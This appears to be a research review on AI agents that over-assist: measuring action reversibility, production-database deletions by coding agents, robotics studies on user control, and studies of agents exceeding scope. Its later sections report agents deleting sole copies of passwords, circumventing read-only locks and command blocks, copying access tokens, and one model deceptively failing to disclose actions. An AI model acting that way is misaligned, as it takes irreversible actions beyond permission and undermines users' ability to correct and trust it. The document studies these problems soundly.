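| Reading a file | 12 | Nothing to undo | 0 minutes |
| Editing a tracked file | 5 | Restore the last commit | 1 minute |
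| Deleting the untracked folder of sample orders | 1 | Write the orders again | 180 minutes |
| Deleting records from the shared server's database | 1 | Restore last night's snapshot and re-enter today's changes | 120 minutes |
| Emailing the other team that the old orders are gone | 1 | Send a correction and answer questions | 30 minutes |

Seventeen of the 20 actions, or 85%, are harmless or easy to reverse. If every action were a mistake, fixing them all would take 335 minutes, including 330 for the other three. If each action has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected repair time for the run is about 17 minutes, of which the seventeen contribute 15 seconds. The share of an agent's actions that can be undone is therefore a poor measure of the run's risk, even if most of its actions can be undone.

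The example also shows that the reversibility ratio doesn't predict how many actions with unavoidable costs a particular run will include. The agent used five tools, for reading, editing, deleting, changing the database and sending email. Only reading and editing fall in the first two classes here, so the ratio is 2/5, and the formula predicts at least 12 actions with unavoidable costs. The run had at most three. The ratio describes what an agent is equipped to do, which is useful for someone deciding which tools to give it.

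A tool's class may also depend on how the agent uses it. Deleting a file is reversible if Git tracks it, but not if it was the only copy. Even reading can cause harm. Zhai and colleagues class fetching a web page as an action that changes nothing, but if the agent includes a customer's name in the page's address, the website's owner receives that name. In the Medicare intrusion, the harm came from what the agent had accessed.

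An agent can often make the three risky actions easier to undo. It can move the folder to an archive, copy the database records to a file before deleting them, and leave the email as a draft. If reversing these takes 1, 10 and 0 minutes, the time needed to undo all 20 actions falls from 335 minutes to 16. Where no such precaution exists, asking will usually be the better choice under the ask-or-act calculation, and three questions interrupt the developer much less than 20.

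### Labelling tools in advance

For an agent to pause before the right three actions, someone has to decide which tools are risky. Waghmare and Sufi, who work at a small company in Singapore called Two Much Labs, tried this in their preprint of 17 November 2026. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Their scale has five levels:

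| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act |
| R1 | Fully restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without authorization |

R1 applies only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Of the 536 tools, 333 were labeled R0. Of the other 203, 115 were labeled R4.

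MCP already lets a tool's makers declare whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these native labels into their scale for 481 tools and compared them with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The native labels were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. If an agent had to ask before using any tool rated R2 or higher, the choice of labels would change whether it had to ask about 61 of the 481 tools.

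Sufi reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, most by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. The draft may be too lenient, or the rules may leave too much to interpretation. We can't tell whether Sufi's labels or the draft's are better, because nobody outside the project has rated the tools. A single label per tool may also be too coarse. For example, when the team closed browser tabs with unsaved text and reopened them, text in plain text boxes came back in their versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

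They also applied their approval rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Some runs contained attacks, in which text was planted in the agent's data to take control of it. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the team could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing.

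The whole difference comes from web requests. The five-level rule treats a request to a website as a possible disclosure once the agent has read any data. Counting web visits as ordinary reading brought the result back down to 18. This supports the idea that reading can be risky, but it doesn't show that five levels work better than two. The finer labels also didn't reduce interruptions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the five-level rule would have caused 1,904 interruptions, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

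### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. Before the agent changes anything, their program searches a handwritten list for actions that would reverse the change. Each entry carries a weight for how confident its author is. An exact reverse scores the full weight, and an action with an irreversible or outside effect scores 0. In between,

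score of a compensable action = confidence × (1 − loss)

If the author has a confidence of 0.95 that a booking can be cancelled and counts the fee as a loss of 0.1, the booking scores 0.855. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks anything below 0.8, so it would block a plan that includes the email to the other team, which scores 0.

The team tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B went from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, while OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the shop. One likely reason for the drop is that the program blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, though a customer may have asked for them. Irreversibility is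 a reason to check what the person wants, but an irreversible action can still be the right one.

The experiment also doesn't show that searching for a way to undo an action improved the results. On the airline tasks, a version that refused almost every change gained 0.087 points over the unguarded agent, while the full method gained 0.080. The scores measured completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the program prevented.

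Research on undoing agents' actions is still scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. It finds some form of rollback in 27 and retrieval of stored information in 269, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The 27 include work on correcting an agent's own memory, which is easier than reversing an effect on the world. If an agent has wrongly noted that "clean up" always means "delete", someone can remove the note, but the files the agent deleted because of it stay deleted. Someone can identify all of those files only if the agent recorded, when it acted, which note led to which action.

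The survey covers a selected set of publications, which Ding and colleagues classified themselves. We also can't infer from it how often users can recover in practice, because Git and database backups work even if a paper about agents doesn't mention them.

### A course platform, deleted and restored

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev, who owns DataTalks.Club, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a file that lists what it has created. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

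Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file over for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because it would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of homework and projects. It also deleted the automatic snapshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists the same losses.

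Grigorev rebuilt the servers and network fairly quickly because Terraform had a description of them, but it had none of the students' work. Around midnight he paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The platform came back online, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, but if the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m. that day, it can't have included anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

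His backups didn't help because the same command could delete both the database and its snapshots. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that the data is readable. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

A second case shows that recovery can depend on how the agent deleted something. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Railway, the company that hosted the data, explains what happened in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent the command directly to Railway's programming interface,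 which carried it out at once. Railway still recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The 48-hour delay now applies to both routes.

PocketOS may have been lucky. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong database through the same interface and asked for help on Railway's forum. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). After the PocketOS case, a third customer lost the tables inside a database that was otherwise intact, and was told that Railway couldn't reverse a command inside a working database unless the customer had made backups (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

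### Noticing in time

Grigorev noticed the mistake within the hour because the course platform went down. Many mistakes are harder to notice, and most ways of undoing them work only for a limited time. A 48-hour delay doesn't help someone who notices on the third day. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't reverse a deletion that goes unnoticed for as long as the Medicare intrusion did, which was up to 54 days.

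Delay also lets other work come to depend on the mistake. Zhai and colleagues express the cost of changing course as a sum:

cost of changing course = cost of compensating actions + work thrown away

If the developer objects ten minutes after the agent builds the background job for the slow export, Git can remove the job in a minute and little else is lost. Two weeks later, a colleague may have spent three days building a monthly sales report that reads the emailed files. Removing the job would still take a minute, but it would break the report. Customers may also have changed their routines after the shop told them to expect an email, and Git can't undo that.

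The experiments by Zhai and colleagues provide little evidence about this second term, because the mistakes had little time to spread. Each revision contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken, and their method discarded fewer than one completed step per run on average.

Software can help separate a mistake from later work. Waghmare and Sufi added a check to some of their undo commands that looked for changes made since the agent's action and stopped the undo if it found any. This protected the later work in every test, but it left the agent's mistake in place until a person decided what to keep. The check could detect a later edit to the same file or table, but it would not have found the monthly report, a separate program that reads the export's output.

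## Why users of assistive robots want to keep control

Some users of robot arms object to help even when the robot does the right thing. Undoing an action helps when an assistant has made a mistake, but it doesn't address this objection. A handful of robotics user studies examine this kind of over-assistance. Most are small, and their results are more mixed than the papers citing them suggest.

### Clicking on an object or steering to it

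In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm once a week for three weeks. Most of them couldn't pick up any of the six test objects unaided. The researchers randomly assigned each person to manual or automatic control. The manual group steered the robot's hand with separate commands for each direction and rotation. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went to it and grasped it. Because the click told the robot which object the user wanted, an unclear goal can't explain any dissatisfaction with the automatic mode.

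At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how the device would affect their lives, scored from −3 to +3. The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
| Mean | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

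The automatic group did the tasks faster and with fewer commands, yet its mean satisfaction score was slightly lower. The sample was tiny and the scores varied widely. If each group had five people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 points in favour of the automatic mode to 1.0 in favour of the manual one, so we can't tell from this study which mode satisfies people more. Each participant also tried only one mode, so none could compare the two, yet later papers often cite the study as evidence that users prefer manual control.

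The automatic mode's speed advantage also shrank with practice. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that by the end of the three weeks both groups took about equally long, although the automatic mode still required significantly less effort. The manual users had improved a lot, and people who have just learned to steer a robot arm may rate it highly partly because of their progress.

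Satisfaction also depended on how well the robot worked. People in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (correlation −0.90), while the correlation in the manual group was only −0.30 and not significant. The lines Kim and colleagues fitted to each group's scores met near the automatic system's best performance. This suggests giving up control made people less satisfied mainly when the robot performed badly. But with about five people per group, one unhappy participant could produce much of this pattern. In exit interviews, participants also said they were satisfied with being in charge when they steered the arm themselves.

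### Faster help that felt less like control

In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person tried both blending and hindsight optimization, a method that helps from the start. One joystick moved the robot's hand across the table and another moved it up and down, so nobody had to switch control modes.

People were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used the joysticks less, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. They rated whether they would like to use each system on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average was 4.9 for blending and 4.1 for hindsight optimization. When they chose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that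 people preferred less help.

Participants' ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted differed less between the methods. For some people, the arm apparently moved as they wished even though they didn't feel they were controlling it.

Recordings of the joystick movements suggest another source of discontent. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the arm do most of the moving and pushed the joystick only to correct it. Another, who preferred blending, often pushed the joystick against the arm's movement. Javdani and colleagues calculated how the arm would have moved if it had known this person's goal, and the pushes sometimes opposed that movement too. The person seems to have wanted a different route, so a better guess about the object would not have settled the disagreement. This participant was still faster with hindsight optimization than with blending.

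### When the task is hard or the robot guesses wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people's preferences depend on the task. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their own bodies, and the robot helped either timidly or aggressively. The object was either easy to reach or at the limit of what the controls allowed. The researchers either told the robot which object was the right one or had it start with the wrong one as its target. The table shows which kind of help people tended to prefer.

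| | Robot has the right object | Robot starts with the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Opinions split | Timid |
| Hard task | Aggressive | Timid |

When the robot guessed the right object, aggressive help was faster for every participant on hard tasks, but on easy tasks some people chose timid help although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. The robot made no wrong guesses in these trials that could explain this choice, but the same people had experienced some elsewhere in the experiment, which may have made them wary.

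The correlation between time saved and preference was 0.66, so differences in time accounted for a little under half of the variation in preference. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong guess loses about five times as much time as a right guess saves.

*Assistive Teleoperation*, a short companion paper by Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), uses task difficulty to explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. Users in You and Hauser's study, who preferred to only click on the goal, had a complex problem to solve. Participants in Kim's study had simpler tasks, and those using manual control eventually became about as fast as those using automatic control. The results from Javdani and colleagues fit this pattern, since participants in the harder feeding study ranked hindsight optimization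 above blending.

Difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation, because these studies also differed in their robots, controls and participants. In Kim's study, manual users took significantly longer with objects on a shelf near the floor than with objects on an easier shelf. But participants rated their satisfaction only once, after using both shelves, so we can't tell whether they would have welcomed more help with the harder one.

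Difficulty can change a person's choice even if they value control equally throughout. Suppose someone would give up 10 seconds per grasp to stay in control, and calculate

average time saved = P(right) × time saved if right − P(wrong) × time lost if wrong

Suppose that on a hard task a robot's right guess saves 20 seconds and a wrong one loses 105. If the robot is wrong 5% of the time, its help saves about 14 seconds on average, and the person accepts it. If it is wrong 10% of the time, its help still saves 7.5 seconds on average, but the person refuses it. On an easy task where a right guess saves only 5 seconds, the same person would refuse even a robot that was never wrong. A person can therefore consistently prefer control on easy tasks and help on hard ones.

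### Letting people set the amount of help

Comparing two fixed methods shows which one people prefer, but not how much help they would choose. Collier and colleagues addressed this with their dial for the robot's weight, a. They first measured the sense of agency directly. With the dial switched off, 24 people grasped a small can at hidden settings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After grasping the can at each setting, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

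People's sense of agency fell as the robot's control weight rose. It also tended to be lower when the hand took a shorter path, so better performance went with a weaker sense of agency. The trade-off wasn't strict, because in some grasps at high control weights the hand followed a nearly ideal path and the person's sense of agency stayed above the neutral midpoint.

Collier and colleagues explain the loss with the comparator model from cognitive science. In this model, people compare the outcome they expect from an action with what happens, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. For the arm, one can measure the mismatch as the angle between the user's command and the resulting movement. If the user pushes right while the robot's command is to go forward at the same speed, the movement deviates from the push by about 14 degrees when a is 0.2, 45 degrees when a is 0.5 and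 76 degrees when a is 0.8. If both commands are to go right, the angle is zero for every value of a.

The model therefore predicts that a robot can take a lot of control without weakening the sense of agency, as long as it moves as the person intends. In the dial study, agency scores were lower when the angle was larger. But the angle tends to grow with the robot's weight, so these data can't show whether people were responding to the angle or the weight. Some studies outside assistive robotics also found that automation can strengthen the sense of agency. In one by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted.

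Participants then used the dial in eight grasps each, for 192 in total. In 54% of these trials, the average setting was at or close to 0.5. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two thirds of the trials nobody changed the setting during the grasp, so this result is weak evidence that people like an equal split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the results, and they suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention.

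The trials away from the default are more informative. The average setting was around 1 in about 20% of trials and 0 in about 5%, so some people chose a lot of help despite a weaker sense of agency. But each person completed eight trials, so a few participants with strong preferences could account for most of these choices.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let people adjust how much a robot helped them. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, first tried steering alone and three fixed levels of help. They then asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" help until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes on average. The operator changed how confident the robot had to be before it helped, how confident it had to be before it gave its full help, and the maximum weight given to the robot's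 commands.

Each person tuned the arm for two tasks, reaching for an object to grasp and reaching for a bowl to scoop from. Of the resulting 34 settings, seven made the person slower than the maximum level of help did, and 14 required more mode switches. These people had tried the maximum and knew it was available, so some of them were apparently willing to accept a slower or more laborious task to keep control. But 27 of the 34 settings were not clearly slower than the maximum.

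The four people with spinal cord injuries increased the robot's help between the first task and the second, while the 13 uninjured people reduced it, even though reducing it made them slower. One possible reason is that the injured participants took longer to make the same number of mode switches, so each switch the robot made for them saved more time. They may value control just as much as the uninjured participants and still choose more help. But with only four injured participants, the difference could also reflect individual taste.

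### Choosing how to be fed

A feeding robot brings a fork to the user's face, where a mistake could hurt. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had ten people with mobility impairments try such a robot with different amounts of automation. In every version, the person chose the food. In the least automated one, they also chose whether the fork should pierce it vertically or at an angle, when the robot should approach, and how the fork should reach their mouth. Other versions automated one of these choices. The researchers also demonstrated several kinds of error that automation could introduce.

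Participants had no clear preference for the versions with more automation. Eight more people took part online by watching videos of an actor. They seemed to prefer the least automatic version, especially when automation errors were frequent, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Collier and colleagues cite this study as showing that participants tended to prefer more effort and more control, which overstates these results.

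Still, the lack of a preference for automation suggests that participants cared about more than effort, since the more automatic versions required less effort from people for whom giving commands can be hard work. But ten participants might be too few to detect a moderate preference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found, in one small group, that people with milder impairments expected more of the robot. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that someone who can do part of a task already has an alternative to the robot, so it has to perform better before they will use it regularly.

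### Four reasons to keep control

People may want control for at least four reasons, and a designer would have to respond to each differently. These studies often treat the wish for control as a single preference.

| Reason | What would make more help acceptable |
|---|---|
| Distrust of errors | Fewer mistakes, or a quick way to stop and correct them |
| Value of doing things oneself | Leaving the parts the person cares about to them |
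| Unpredictable help | Movements that the person expects, or practice with the robot |
| Bodily independence | A robot that lets the person do without a caregiver's help |

The explanation with the most support is that users distrust the robot because it makes errors. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants preferred timid help when the robot was wrong, and people in Kim's automatic group were less satisfied when they needed more clicks. People may also judge a robot's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, only two of the 19 people who failed while steering without help commented on their own performance.

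A person who distrusts the robot may only want to be able to step in, not to steer it. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with two researchers who have quadriplegia to design a robot on this principle, described in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. With one of the two researchers, they listed what can go wrong at a meal, such as the user coughing or getting drawn into a conversation, or food falling off the fork. Their robot moves by itself, but the user can pause it, send it back or redirect it at any time. That researcher or the other, along with five other people with motor impairments, used it to eat meals in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. Most users rated it better than a caregiver for independence and control.

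If people value doing things themselves, that would explain why some refuse help even from a robot that makes no mistakes. The best evidence for this is the split on easy tasks in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, along with the exit interviews in Kim's study. The uninjured people who turned down help from Gopinath's arm may also have enjoyed the challenge. But steering a robot can be fun for an hour in a laboratory without being fun at every meal. If doing the task oneself raises self-esteem, Kim's manual group should also have scored higher on that part of the questionnaire, but it scored lower. The groups were too small for this to count heavily against the idea.

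In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, the main complaint seems to have been that the help was unpredictable. One participant said that hindsight optimization did things they hadn't expected. Another disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Learning this should have made less difference if the participant had mainly wanted to do the work themselves.

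By contrast, some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the aggressive arm without realizing they weren't in control, because it moved as they intended. This fits the comparator model, and it means a person's feeling of control can be a poor guide to how much they have. A designer who only wants users to feel in control could build a robot that predicts them well, but that wouldn't help a user who wants to be able to overrule the robot.

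Bodily independence, by contrast, can be a reason to want more automation. One of the two researchers with quadriplegia had long let only his mother feed him. He hoped that with a robot "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge." The robot would still lift the fork, but it mattered to him that he could learn to adapt to it and eat without another person feeding him. Measured by a, such a robot takes nearly all the control, but the user's alternative is often a caregiver, who takes even more.

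### What depends on disability or physical contact

Of the four reasons, only bodily independence clearly requires a disability. A person who can feed themselves gains no independence from a robot that feeds them. This reason applies even when the robot doesn't touch its user, since an arm that fetches a drink from a shelf also spares the user from asking someone for help. Contact probably strengthens the reason, because being fed by another person is more intimate than being handed a glass.

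People can distrust a robot's errors without having a disability or being touched by the robot. The students in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment disliked wrong guesses although the robot was only reaching for objects on a table. But both disability and contact make errors more serious. The feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues built aborts its approach to the face if it measures a force of more than one newton, about the weight of 100 grams. A user who can't push the arm away depends more on such limits, and on a stop button within reach, than someone who can.

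Unpredictable help also bothers people who have no disability and aren't touching the robot, but only if they notice that the assistant did something different from what they expected. Someone who clicks on an object and looks away may see only the result.

Doing things oneself also has value without disability or contact, but we don't know how disability changes that value. Someone who can do few things alone may value each of them more, or may prefer to save their energy for things that interest them more than picking up a cup. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results to disabled users, whose experience of agency may differ. Gopinath's study is the only one here that compares people with and without injuries on the same robot, and it included just four people with injuries.

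Three of the four reasons could therefore apply to a developer who delegates work to a language-model agent. The developer may not trust the agent to avoid errors, may be surprised by how it does the job, or may want to write some of the code personally. Unlike a feeding robot, the agent does not bring a fork near the user's face or replace a caregiver.

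## Language-model agents that do more than they were asked

A language-model agent asked to fix a bug may do more than fix it. This is a form of over-assistance, which in a robot arm mostly means taking too much control over a movement. A language-model agent can over-assist by doing extra work, by interrupting the user at a bad moment, or by exceeding its permissions.

### One bug fix, overdone in three ways

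Suppose the developer in the slow export example has added "keep the download immediate." The agent correctly decides to read the orders in batches, and the repair works. The table shows what else the agent might do.

| Form of over-assistance | What the agent also does | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested extra work | Reorganizes the export code and adds a second file format | Leaving out changes the repair doesn't need |
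| Unwelcome timing | Interrupts the developer four times with suggestions | Saving suggestions for the final report |
| Action beyond permission | Copies real customers' orders from the live database to test the repair | Restricting its access, or asking first |

If the agent had built the background job instead, it would have misread the goal. In a broad sense, all of these errors misread what the developer wants, since disliking interruptions is a preference too. But they need different remedies. Asking which repair the developer wants would prevent the background job, but for the agent that interrupts too often, asking would be a fifth interruption.

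Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at how often such problems occur in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back, and labelled each with one or more problems. These were the most relevant:

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer meant | 27.0% |
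| Took actions beyond the stated scope | 10.2% |

The last row amounts to about one episode for every 12 or 13 sessions. This probably understates over-assistance, because a developer who deletes an unwanted function without complaining leaves no trace of the problem in the log. Some of the violated constraints were also limits on what the agent could do, such as a ban on destructive commands, though many were about how to write the code.

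### Extra work in the finished code

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) compared 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) from 18 models with patches that human developers had written for the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. But most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and outside test files the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

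The team then removed each block of changed code, one at a time, and reran the benchmark's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's. A stricter check reversed the order, with agents doing worse by 4.5 percentage points. But that check also counts a block as needed if it produces the same behaviour as the developer's patch, which favours the developers. We therefore can't say whether agents or developers add more unnecessary code.

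Reviewers still have to spend time on unneeded code, because 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, such as by raising an error on unusual input. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code rather than tests or documentation. Models that solved more of these tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

Many developers would welcome the extra tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests that agents added caught 68% of small bugs the researchers had planted, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. An edit that is good practice for these developers can still be over-assistance for one who wants only a three-line change.

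Extra code can also break a repair that would otherwise work. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task that required adding one option to a program for writing tables. An agent working alone solved it in 24 lines. When other agents reviewed the plan, one asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The main agent added code for that case and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. This is a single case, but it shows how a reasonable question about a hypothetical user can lead an agent to do more than it was asked.

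Some agents change code when the user has only asked about it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway through, and had a language model continue as the user for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

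These figures include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automatic judge on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. It's also hard to tell whether the agent did extra work or misread the request. "Why is this slow?" can be a request for an explanation or a polite way of asking for a fix, and a colleague might misread it too.

Agents can remove some of the excess themselves. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every change and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found 36% of the unneeded code blocks. About a third of what they dropped was needed, though this broke only 1.8% of the patches.

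### Suggestions at the wrong moment

Research on proactive programming assistants, which offer help before anyone asks, is largely about timing. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested an assistant whose design was based on earlier research about interruptions. It tries to step in when the programmer's mental workload is low, such as when they are idle, and reacts to implicit signals as well as direct messages. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) tested proactive suggestions in a professional code editor for five days. The suggestions appeared when a developer wrote an ambiguous prompt, declined an edit by the AI, or committed code.

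*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports on 18 people who used a care and wellbeing assistant for two weeks. Timing accounted for 40% of the variance in whether they accepted its help, and they accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. But people may be more inclined to call a moment appropriate when they like the suggestion, which could explain part of this effect. A programmer absorbed in a bug may also react differently from someone who has just expressed frustration to a wellbeing assistant.

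Delegation makes it harder for an agent to tell when to interrupt. An assistant inside a code editor can detect that the programmer has stopped typing, but an agent usually can't tell whether the developer is reading an important email or waiting for something to do. Delegation also makes many interruptions unnecessary. The agent may need to know at once whether it can copy customer data, but it can save a suggestion about a second file format until it has finished the repair.

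### Acting beyond the permission given

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents for unauthorized actions in 500 ordinary scenarios, each with a safe way to finish the task. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of some passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent programs they tried deleted the passwords.

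Across about 7,500 runs, how often a model overstepped depended heavily on the program around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, a program that stops to ask before continuing. Asking didn't seem to keep agents from finishing their tasks. Averaged over three models, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The agents also ran without their usual permission checks, so the results don't show how often Claude Code would overstep with its approval prompts switched on.

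Writing limits into an agent's instructions can help, but the size of the benefit varies. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% when the instruction didn't state what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. In the full set, where the wording and files also varied, stating the limit lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

Lim and Neo found a stronger effect in a scenario where the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably take such a lock for a faulty setting, so they repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped entirely, so they seem not to have recognized the lock as a limit before. Kimi K3 still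 tried to get around it in 13 sessions, and sometimes quoted the rule while looking for a way around it.

Developers of these models report similar behaviour in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and risks. Lim and Neo quote OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model doing things the user hadn't authorized in order to keep a task running. In one case, it copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 evaded a block on Git commands by calling Git under another name, and describes such attempts as rare. Moonshot writes that Kimi K3 can be excessively proactive, and suspects training on long tasks is the reason. These reports establish that the behaviour occurs in real use, but the quoted examples don't show how often.

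### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a report in The Wall Street Journal, says that the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking the user's permission, and that it relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose what it had done. This behavior makes overreach harder to correct, because a user who is away relies on the agent's report.

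The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says it is difficult to balance staying within scope with pushing through obstacles.

Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles in a month, of which 90 are accidents, such as a misspelled folder name, and 10 are deliberate barriers. Pushing past all of them would finish the work but break ten limits, while stopping at all of them would interrupt the user 90 times for nothing. Training the agent to be more or less persistent reduces one of these problems but worsens the other, unless the agent also gets better at telling accidents from barriers. The project rule in Lim and Neo's test helped two of the models do this.

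The public accounts give no rates, so we can't tell how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped or how it would compare with the models Qu and colleagues tested. The decision does suggest that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to delay a product.

### How much control people want to keep

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) reports on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99. The developers valued agents for making them more productive but kept control of the software's design, mainly because they cared about its quality. They enjoyed collaborating with agents more than handing tasks over completely, and judged which tasks were suitable for agents.

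This resembles robot users' wish for control, but developers may be less and less able to exercise control by reading code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Reading that much at one line a second would take about three to six hours.

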